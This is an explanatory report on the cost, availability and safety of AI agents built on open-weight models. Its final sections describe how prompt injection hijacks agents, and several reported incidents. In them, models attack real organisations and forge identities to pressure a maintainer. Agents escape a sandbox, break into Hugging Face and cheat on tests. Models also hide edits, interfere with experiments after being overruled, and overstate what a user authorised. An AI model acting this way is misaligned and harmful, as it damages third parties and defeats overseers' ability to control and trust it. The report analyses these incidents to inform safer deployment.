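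In the same experiment, the researchers addressed the problem of assigning one reward to many decisions. They went back to a decision, kept everything before it, and tried several alternatives from that point, rather than running every training attempt from the beginning. This made it easier to tell how that decision affected the result. The reward also accounts for luck, so a decision followed by one success in one try receives 0.83, while one followed by four successes in four tries receives 0.996. When the researchers used separate, complete attempts instead, the average on GAIA and HLE fell from 14.2 to 10.0.

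In *SciOrch*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026) used a similar tree of alternatives to save money, because every training step required a paid call to a closed model. Branches with the same early steps shared the cost of those calls. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on just 176 scientific questions, many with figures to interpret, and let it send parts of each question to any of 16 models, all closed.

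On 240 test questions, SciOrch averaged 55.2% over five runs, about five questions ahead of the best single model, Gemini 3 Pro, at 52.9%. The team drew 94 of the questions only from those that at least one of five closed models could answer, which suits a system that chooses among those models. SciOrch also led on the other 146, by 49.3% to 46.6% in a single run. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 27.5% on its own. Training that model to answer the questions itself added less than four points, far less than it gained from learning which model to use.

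In SciOrch's early trials, a 4-billion-parameter controller produced no valid plans, whereas E³-Orch worked with a 3-billion-parameter one. The tasks differed because SciOrch's model had to interpret images. E³-Orch also specifically rewarded plans that were well formed and could run. Neither experiment establishes a minimum size, but a builder who uses a model with fewer than 8 billion parameters should expect to devote part of the training to getting usable plans.

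A controller also has to check results, and the small models have shown less ability to do this. SciOrch combines its workers' answers without verifying them, and its developers warn that it can confidently return a well-written but wrong answer. A small model that cannot solve a problem will often be unable to tell whether a stronger model has solved it, unless the scaffold gives it a test to run.

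Open weights also give a builder less independence in a mixed system than they appear to. The builder has the controller's weights, but the closed workers' providers can still raise prices, retire a model or refuse service, and they receive whatever the controller sends them. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a company there could not legitimately use it as a worker. The drop in ToolOrchestra's performance when GPT-5 was removed from its set of workers gives some idea of how losing a provider could affect a system.

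### Trying more than once

Someone who wants to avoid closed workers can spend the money on repeated attempts by an open model instead. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that K3 finished one attempt in ten, while the strongest closed model finished six or seven in ten. If each K3 attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 52% with seven attempts, 65% with ten, and 90% with 22. K3 would therefore need about ten attempts to match the closed model's success rate on a single attempt.

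One success in ten attempts is weak evidence for p, however, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Matching the closed model would take two attempts at the highest rate and about 350 at the lowest. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so the true rate determines whether repeated attempts are practical.

Repeated attempts help less than the formula predicts when a model keeps failing the same tasks, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed. Each attempt also has to start from the same state. A tester can reset a simulated network, but an agent that has sent the wrong email or deleted the wrong file cannot start over.

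Even then, somebody has to recognise the attempt that worked. Suppose the controller keeps trying until a result passes a check, and the check accepts every correct result but also a share f of the wrong ones. The probability that the accepted result is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Wrong results that pass the check | Model that succeeds 10% of the time | Model that succeeds 65% of the time |
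|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 99% |
| 5% | 69% | 97% |
| 20% | 36% | 90% |

More attempts do not improve these figures, because each one is another chance for a wrong result to pass the check. An imperfect check hurts the weaker model far more, since most of its submissions are wrong. A builder who uses repeated attempts to make up for a weaker controller therefore needs a better check than a builder who pays for the stronger one.

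When no check exists, the usual substitute is to have the model answer several times and take the most common answer, but this fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. In the SciOrch experiments, voting raised GPT-5.4 only from 50.8% to 51.3% on the 240 questions, at nearly six times the cost. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 more, from 38.3% to 46.3%, but that was still below Gemini 3 Pro's score with a single answer.

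In the SciOrch team's survey, the best single model answered 42% of one set of scientific questions correctly, but for 89% of the questions, at least one surveyed model was right. SciOrch itself, a trained controller, scored 49% on the half of the set it was tested on, so it could not reliably pick out the right answers even though most were available. Software is the easiest case for repeated attempts because tests can identify the successful ones. The same tests can serve as the reward in post-training, which makes success more dependable and reduces the number of failed attempts on each task.

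## Who can build and run an agent on open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but turning it into a working agent takes money, machines with enough memory, people who can keep them running, a scaffold, and a licence that permits the intended use. A builder without the machines can pay a hosting company to run the model. This is cheaper to start and needs much less expertise, but it makes the builder dependent on a supplier, as with a closed model.

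### Memory and machines

A large model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit in the memory of the graphics processors. Developers save memory by storing each parameter in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 4 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 4 gigabytes and the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 needs 1,400 gigabytes.

Many people already own a computer that can run the smaller model. According to AI World, a gaming graphics card costing about $1,500 runs Microsoft's Phi-4, a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory runs a 30-billion-parameter coding model, and a desk-side workstation can run a model with 106 billion parameters.

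Kimi K3 needs data-centre hardware. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1,561 gigabytes in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). That total includes scaling factors for blocks of parameters and the part of the model that processes images. Twenty of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 processors would just hold the file, but Hyperstack needed 32, because the software has to split the model evenly and Kimi K3's dimensions allow 16 or 32 processors but nothing in between. Renting them cost $64 an hour, at a discount rate that lets Hyperstack take the machines back when it needs them.

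Newer processors have more memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight Nvidia B300 processors. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to NVIDIA (2026). This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

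An agent's history also takes up memory. Hyperstack's server had an advertised context window of a million tokens, but its log shows room for only 140,352 tokens at a time across all requests, which a few agents on long tasks could fill.

Amazon's Ergo is much easier to fit in a server's memory. TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in a business directory, lists its size as 626 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which is plausible for a model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* says a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold Ergo and leave plenty of room for agents' histories.

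| Model | Size at 4 bits | Hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model | 4 GB | A laptop or gaming card |
| Amazon Ergo | 626 GB | One server with eight H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | One server with eight B300s (barely), or four with eight H100s each |

A builder can also choose a smaller but less capable model. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Mozilla put the best open-weight model of any size three points below the closed leader, the best for a single server ten points below, and the best for one graphics processor twenty-three points below. Mozilla apparently had a more ordinary server in mind than a B300, since Kimi K3 just fits on a B300 server.

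### Hosting skill and licences

Hyperstack's copy of Kimi K3 was answering requests eleven minutes after launch, but its engineers first had to connect four servers on a private network, download the full model to each, and find memory settings that let it load. Running the model for many users is harder. vLLM's deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, recommends several servers for real traffic.

The scaffold needs work too. Kimi K3 occasionally writes a tool call in a format that its own software cannot read, so vLLM advises builders to check each call and retry the bad ones. Each request to Kimi K3 should also include the model's earlier reasoning, which a scaffold written for another model may discard. NVIDIA also leaves the guardrails to the user.

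The licence matters most to companies that want to sell access to the model. Kimi K2's licence required only that very large products display the model's name, according to Willison (2026). Kimi K3's licence lets a company use the model internally for free, but requires a hosting business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. The technology-policy blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because nearly all cloud companies exceed it.

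The agreement also creates a legal risk for American hosts. Interconnected cites the trade-controls expert Peter Harrell, who argues that courts might treat a download of open weights as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, which the US government could block more easily. An agent builder who rents Kimi K3 from an American host shares that risk even without a contract with Moonshot.

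### What a completed task costs

Hosts charge by the token, but the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of running an agent. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a multi-turn chat, and that using more tokens did not lead to higher success rates.

CAISI's comparison of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro with the closed GPT-5.4 mini shows why token prices are hard to interpret. These were the prices per million tokens:

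| Type of token | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

An agent's scaffold resends the whole history at each step, so most of the input is cached text, which the provider has already processed and stored. *MKA* (2026), which tested closed models on professional tasks, found that 94–98% of input tokens came from the cache.

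A task that uses 2 million cached input tokens, 100,000 new ones and 30,000 output tokens costs $0.31 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $0.36 with GPT-5.4 mini. If the host offered no caching and charged the full price for all input, the same task would cost $3.76 with DeepSeek and $1.71 with GPT-5.4 mini.

CAISI measured the cost of running DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. CAISI averaged the cost only over tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out the cost of failed attempts. This probably matters little here because the two models have similar overall ability, but it would matter much more in a comparison with a stronger model.

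*Claw-Eval* (2026) ran each model three times on every task and divided the total cost, including failed runs, by the number of tasks the model solved all three times.

| Model | Weights | Cost per run | Tasks solved three times out of three | Cost per task solved three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | $0.63 | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | $0.07 | 42.2% | $0.50 |
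| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | $0.05 | 48.4% | $0.31 |

DeepSeek V3.2 was nine times cheaper than Opus 4.6 per run, but only about five times cheaper per reliably solved task. Gemini 3 Flash, a small closed model, was both cheaper and more reliable than DeepSeek, so a builder's cheapest option may not be an open model.

Even these figures leave out the damage a failure does. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and each failure costs a further f for someone to notice it and undo it. If the builder retries until an attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent, then on average

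cost per completed task = c / p + f × (1 − p) / p

For example, a closed controller might cost $2.00 per attempt and succeed 90% of the time, while an open one might cost $0.50 and succeed 60% of the time.

| Cost of each failure | Closed controller | Open controller |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.22 | $0.83 |
| $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| $10 | $3.33 | $7.50 |
| $50 | $7.78 | $34.17 |

The open controller is cheaper only while a failure costs less than $2.50, which is two and a half minutes of work for someone paid $60 an hour. It therefore suits jobs where a program can catch and discard failures for almost nothing, such as writing code for which good tests already exist. If a person has to read every result, the closed controller is probably cheaper despite costing four times as much per attempt.

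Failed attempts also tend to cost more than successful ones. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), they cost 1.27 times as much and took about four times as long. The model with the lowest token price, GPT-5-nano, took 144 minutes per task on average, compared with 47 for DeepSeek V3.2.

Switching to a better scaffold can save more money than switching to a cheaper model. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same ten security tasks in several scaffolds. The model solved all ten for $8.58 (86 cents each) in a scaffold called OpenCode, but only five for $49.34 (nearly $10 per solved task) in one from the Cybench benchmark. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found a similar effect in a closed model. Shortening the agent's history, which ought to save money, raised GPT-5.5's cost per task from $0.34 to $2.67 because the agent kept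 rechecking its work.

Running one's own copy saves money only if the machines stay busy. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Hyperstack's machines cost $64 an hour, which would buy 6.4 million output tokens at Moonshot's price. To match that, the machines would have to generate almost 1,800 tokens a second, and vLLM measured 118 a second for a single user of Kimi K3 on newer processors. Counting input would lower the threshold, perhaps by a lot, since agents read far more than they write. Renting by the token is still the better choice for a builder with one or two agents, unless the data has to stay in-house.

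### Who uses open models and what stops them

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey, run with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed models, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models ran them in production, meaning in a product that real users rely on, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

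Together, these figures imply that about 40% of all the developers had an open model in production and about 45% had a closed one, a much smaller gap than 12 points. Some of the difference may also come from casual use. Trying an open model costs little, so more developers may try one without meaning to put it in a product.

SlashData attributes the limited adoption of open models to the work of running them. Among professional developers, the share using closed models in production rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the share using open models rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData argues that large companies would have overcome the obstacle if it were money or expertise.

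The complaints in Mozilla's results only partly fit that explanation. High infrastructure or computing costs were the most common complaint, at 27%, followed by security, privacy or compliance at 26%, maintenance at 24% and complex deployment at 23%. Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Mozilla also compared developers who had given up on open models with those who still used them. The two groups named cost and compliance at similar rates, but those who had given up were more likely to name operational problems. Most users of open models may tolerate the cost and compliance problems, while the daily work of running the models may lead some to give up.

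Compliance can also favour open models. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads, and a company in one of them may have to run its controller on local machines. But the survey asked about AI in applications generally, so it may understate how hard it is to run agents, which need long histories and reliable tool calls.

Use of open models is growing quickly, according to usage data. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens there had open weights, and DeepSeek overtook Google as the developer receiving the most requests. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open models' share of tokens on a similar service, run by Vercel, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

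Data from these services probably overstate the open models' share. The services attract developers who like to switch between models, while a company committed to one closed model can buy access directly from its maker and not be counted. Token counts also give cheap bulk work more weight than a few expensive tasks. Still, open models are heavily used. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

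### Whether the gap concentrates power

Hosted open models make it unlikely that a few companies will decide who can build most agents, though those companies could decide who builds the most capable ones if the best controllers are closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, and Willison reports that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. Ergo is cheaper, at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Amazon's cloud, according to TrustList. A small company can build a capable agent on either model without owning a server or asking a closed developer for permission.

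The worry is more justified for the longest tasks. Amazon tested Ergo and its rivals on DeepSWE, a public software test, and on Ultra Long Horizon, a set of internal tasks that Amazon kept out of training.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Ultra Long Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 44.9 |
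| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 13.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 69.5 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, previous generation | 69.2 | 7.3 |

The open models match the closed ones on the public test, but on the long tasks Fable 5.2 scores three and a half times as high as Ergo. Amazon's own tasks may suit Ergo better than they suit other open models, but Amazon had no reason to exaggerate the lead of its closed competitors. All three open models in the table beat GPT-5.5, which was among the best closed models in the spring. So open models seem to reach a given level of ability months, rather than years, after closed ones, but someone who needs the hardest tasks done now has only a few suppliers to choose from.

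Those suppliers can refuse to provide their models. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding-tool company owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms (Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor*, 2026). Governments can also force suppliers to restrict access. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Martin, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, 2026). Anthropic cut access to both models, and LBC reports that it asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls 18 days after Fable 5 went offline. An agent that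 depended on Fable 5 would have needed another controller in the meantime, but nobody could have switched off a downloaded model this way.

However, downloading a model does not give anyone the means to train the next one. Training takes computing power that few companies can afford, and even Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups after launching Kimi K3 because it was short of machines. The companies that do train open models may also stop publishing them. Interconnected notes that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and that Alibaba has experimented with offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud. A downloaded copy would keep working, but if the leading models' time horizons continued to double every 3.6 months, they would grow tenfold in a year while the copy's stayed the same.

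Most of the leading open models also come from a few Chinese companies. Chinese developers built seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) names Xiaomi's and DeepSeek's models among those that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook. A builder whose customers or government won't accept a Chinese model has had to use a weaker one.

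Ergo narrows that difference considerably. On AI SWE, another of Amazon's held-out tests, it scored 65.4, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 58.6 and the next-best American open model, Inkling 2 Small, at 51.3. Each attempt cost $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Dividing by the success rates gives $2.16 per completed task for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a saving of about 20%.

Amazon, already one of the largest sellers of computing power, designed Ergo to run best on its own chips. TechCrunch, quoted by Slashdot, questions how easily other companies will be able to run it at first. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a faster mode, in limited preview on Amazon's newest chips, writes 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the standard service. A builder who needs that speed has to rent it from Amazon,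 even with a copy of the weights.

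## Whether a better planner makes a safer agent

The cost formula for a completed task assumes that a person can notice and undo every failure at a fixed price. Some failures cost far more, and some are permanent. An agent blunders when it does damage by mistake, for example by deleting the wrong folder. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, so that it works for the attacker. An agent can also pursue the user's goal by unauthorised means, such as using a password it happens to find.

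A better planner should make fewer mistakes. It is less clear that it would be harder to hijack, and it may be better at finding methods that nobody thought to forbid.

### Blunders

Anthropic's models seem to have become less destructive as they became more capable. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, the final version of Claude Mythos Preview attempted destructive actions in 0.3% of cases and was less destructive than the weaker Opus 4.6. Anthropic found that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs or claim to have finished work it had not done. Anthropic also changed its safety training between models, so better planning may not be the cause.

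A lower error rate can mean more damage per task, because people give better controllers longer tasks. Suppose a weak controller makes an unrecoverable error on one step in 1,000, and its owner gives it only 20-step tasks. It does lasting damage in 2% of them. A stronger controller that errs on one step in 5,000 but runs 500-step tasks does lasting damage in 9.5% of them. The stronger controller is still safer for the same amount of work, since the weak one would have a 39% chance of doing lasting damage over 500 steps. But by running those steps as one task instead of 25, the owner gives up 24 chances to check the work before it continues. The commentary on Mythos makes a similar point, that behaviour can improve on average while the remaining failures become more severe.

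These comparisons involve only closed models, so they provide no evidence on whether open-weight controllers blunder more. For ordinary failures, much of the difference between open and closed models disappears when their ability is matched, as it did between GPT-5.4 mini and the open models in CAISI's software tests. A difference in blunders may also be mostly due to ability, but blunders depend too on what a controller does when it is unsure. It may wipe a disk by guessing when stopping to ask would have done no harm, and developers can train a model to ask without making it a better planner. To settle the question, a tester would have to run open and closed models of equal ability in the same scaffold and count unrecoverable actions separately from other failures.

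Good planning also doesn't help when the agent has misunderstood the task. In September 2026 Anthropic described four runs of a hacking exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company. A setup error had left the agent connected to the internet, where it found a real company with the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, so it broke in, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

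### Hijacking

Hijacking works because an agent's prompt mixes trusted instructions with untrusted data, as CAISI's *Technical Blog* explained in January 2025. The attacker puts instructions in an email, file or web page that looks like ordinary material for the task. An agent asked to summarise the morning's email might then send the user's files to a stranger.

In 2025 DeepSeek's open-weight models were much easier to hijack than leading American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on US frontier models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The announcement gives the ratio but not the underlying rates. Since DeepSeek's rate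 cannot exceed 100%, the average US rate was at most about 8%.

The ratio does not isolate the effect of open weights, because the best US model was more capable than DeepSeek's on almost every benchmark, and one of the four US models evaluated, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights.

By July 2026, an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, could resist well-known attacks. In HijackEval, a private test, CAISI has agents work with simulated emails, calendar entries and documents that contain hidden attacks. CAISI collected 31 public attacks, used a separate set of scenarios to find the most effective ones against each model, and ran those in the test. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran an automated search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models.

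Tailored attacks are the better guide to what a determined attacker could do, but the test of them covered only one malicious task and one delivery route, compared with four tasks and three routes for the public attacks. The closed models also ran with their providers' filters on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. That comparison is fair for a buyer, who gets the filters with the closed model, but some of the closed models' lead may come from the filters, and a builder who added a good filter to GLM-5.2 might narrow the gap.

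Resistance to known attacks is weak evidence that an agent is safe. In CAISI's 2025 experiment, the strongest existing attack hijacked Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. Open weights may make it easier to tailor attacks to a model, since an attacker can practise on a private copy without a provider noticing.

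Closed models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000, so even a model that was hijacked in only one attempt in 10,000 would have had an 85% chance of failing at least once.

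Some models gave in to attacks far more often than others, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A less resistant controller is therefore exposed to attacks that people developed for other models, as well as those developed for it.

A poor planner can also look more secure than it is, because it may fail to complete the attacker's task even after being hijacked. In CAISI's 2025 experiment, attacks often got the agent to run a malicious program, but seldom got it to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. If some of those failures happened because the model lost track of the steps, a better planner would do more harm once hijacked. Better planning therefore doesn't ensure resistance to hijacking, and a buyer has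 to test for that separately.

Resistance to hijacking also does not keep an agent within its permissions. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a hijacking benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the contest. A few weeks later, the same model attacked a real software project unrelated to its task.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses challenges in simulated networks to measure how well models can attack computer systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in late July 2026 in which agents had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it usually did, and had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations.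 AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

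The agent had no instructions either to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so. AISI concluded that it acted as it did to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means, which may have led the agent to try others. That explains only part of the behaviour, because the agent also overstepped in runs where it had everything it needed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These rates are rough, partly because the runs were not independent. For example, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

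During the run, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explained the attack. The researchers took the agent's condensed history from just before it submitted the code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" prevented the attack in all but three of 25 cases.

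The missing information had mattered to Opus 4.7 but made little difference to Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for treating people as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, which many human programmers also use.

This experiment tested seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Six of them often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When they were asked a simpler question, whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it recognised that it might be in a test. All seven models were closed, so the experiment gives no direct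 evidence about open ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's models going further in the same month. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of breaking into software, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. Most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They found flaws in it that let them onto the internet, and they used it as a message board to share discoveries and divide up the work.

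Some agents then searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. Between July 10 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face detected an intrusion by AI agents and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but at first it did not know which model was responsible. On July 20, OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in.

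Tasks that looked impossible also contributed. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read online that the test also checked the method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

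Training had probably encouraged this, since reward training strengthens any behavior that passes the checks, including cheating. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them.

Working as a team made matters worse. One agent paused because attacking Hugging Face seemed unauthorised, then treated another agent's "GO" on the message board as permission and carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking". Both a controller and the workers it directs need a way to tell whose approval counts.

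OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate of compromise could drop more than 100-fold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT service's scaffold and instructions. The incident is therefore good evidence of what a capable model may do without those protections, but not of how often customers' agents break into things. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents arose from different failures but all involved a lack of monitoring.

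### Ability and willingness

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, separates dangerous ability from misalignment, which is behaviour that developers and users did not intend. A model can have either one without the other, and CSIS treats the Hugging Face break-in as a case of both. For an agent that might use unauthorised means, the two combine roughly like this:

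chance of harm = chance that it oversteps × chance that it succeeds

Better planning makes a harmful attempt more likely to succeed. Breaking into Hugging Face took many steps over several days, and a weak planner with the same inclination would have failed early and harmlessly. Planning ability is less closely linked to willingness to do harm. In a simulated version of one of its own incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, whereas the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. At those rates, a newer model would be more dangerous only if its attempts succeeded more than 2.7 times as often. Anthropic found that adding alignment training reduced biased reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment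 was simulated.

Some evidence suggests that open-weight models overstep too. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a fictional experiment at an AI company. The agent had objected to the experiment on ethical grounds, and its managers had overruled it. The table shows how often some of the models blocked or altered the experiment anyway.

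| Model | Weights | Runs with unauthorised interference, out of 20 | Of which hidden from the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 19 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 13 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 11 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Open | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 2 | 0 |

The two open models fall in the middle. Each model had 20 runs, so DeepSeek V4's true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models, partly because they developed the scenario by testing it on a few of them. The agents here were trying to stop a task, whereas Mythos 5 was trying to complete one. Still, the results give no reason to think open-weight models are more or less obedient than closed ones.

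Lynch and colleagues also describe an incident that happened outside a test. An agent running in OpenClaw, a scaffold that gives agents broad permissions, submitted code to a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The attack took very little technical skill, so a less capable controller is not safe by default.

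The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim that better planning reduces blunders and increases the danger from unauthorised means. Mythos 5.1 shows both tendencies. It ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models, yet Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases in which it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A weaker agent might have stopped at the broken check. But training can make models less willing to use unauthorised means even as they become more capable of it, so the danger need not rise with every new model.

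Builders who use open-weight models cannot rely for long on those models being too weak to cause harm. Kimi K3.1 Pro has already passed Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 in a different configuration, on one general index. It remains far behind the leading closed models on very long tasks. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro also has to supply the scaffold, instructions and filters that a closed provider would include.

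### Checks before granting permissions

A developer's safety report is a useful starting point, but it cannot replace a deployer's own tests. A month before AISI's incident, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's alignment risk "very low" in its report on the model. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release testing had not indicated misalignment this severe.

To test for blunders, the deployer can run the controller on a copy of the real system, with the intended tools and tasks of the intended length, and count every irreversible action. Some tasks should include ambiguous instructions or missing files, because guessing does damage in those cases. Rare errors take many runs to find. A controller that does something destructive in 0.3% of runs has a 74% chance of completing 100 runs without doing so. The table shows how much a clean record proves, if the runs are independent and resemble real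 work.

| Runs without a destructive action | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

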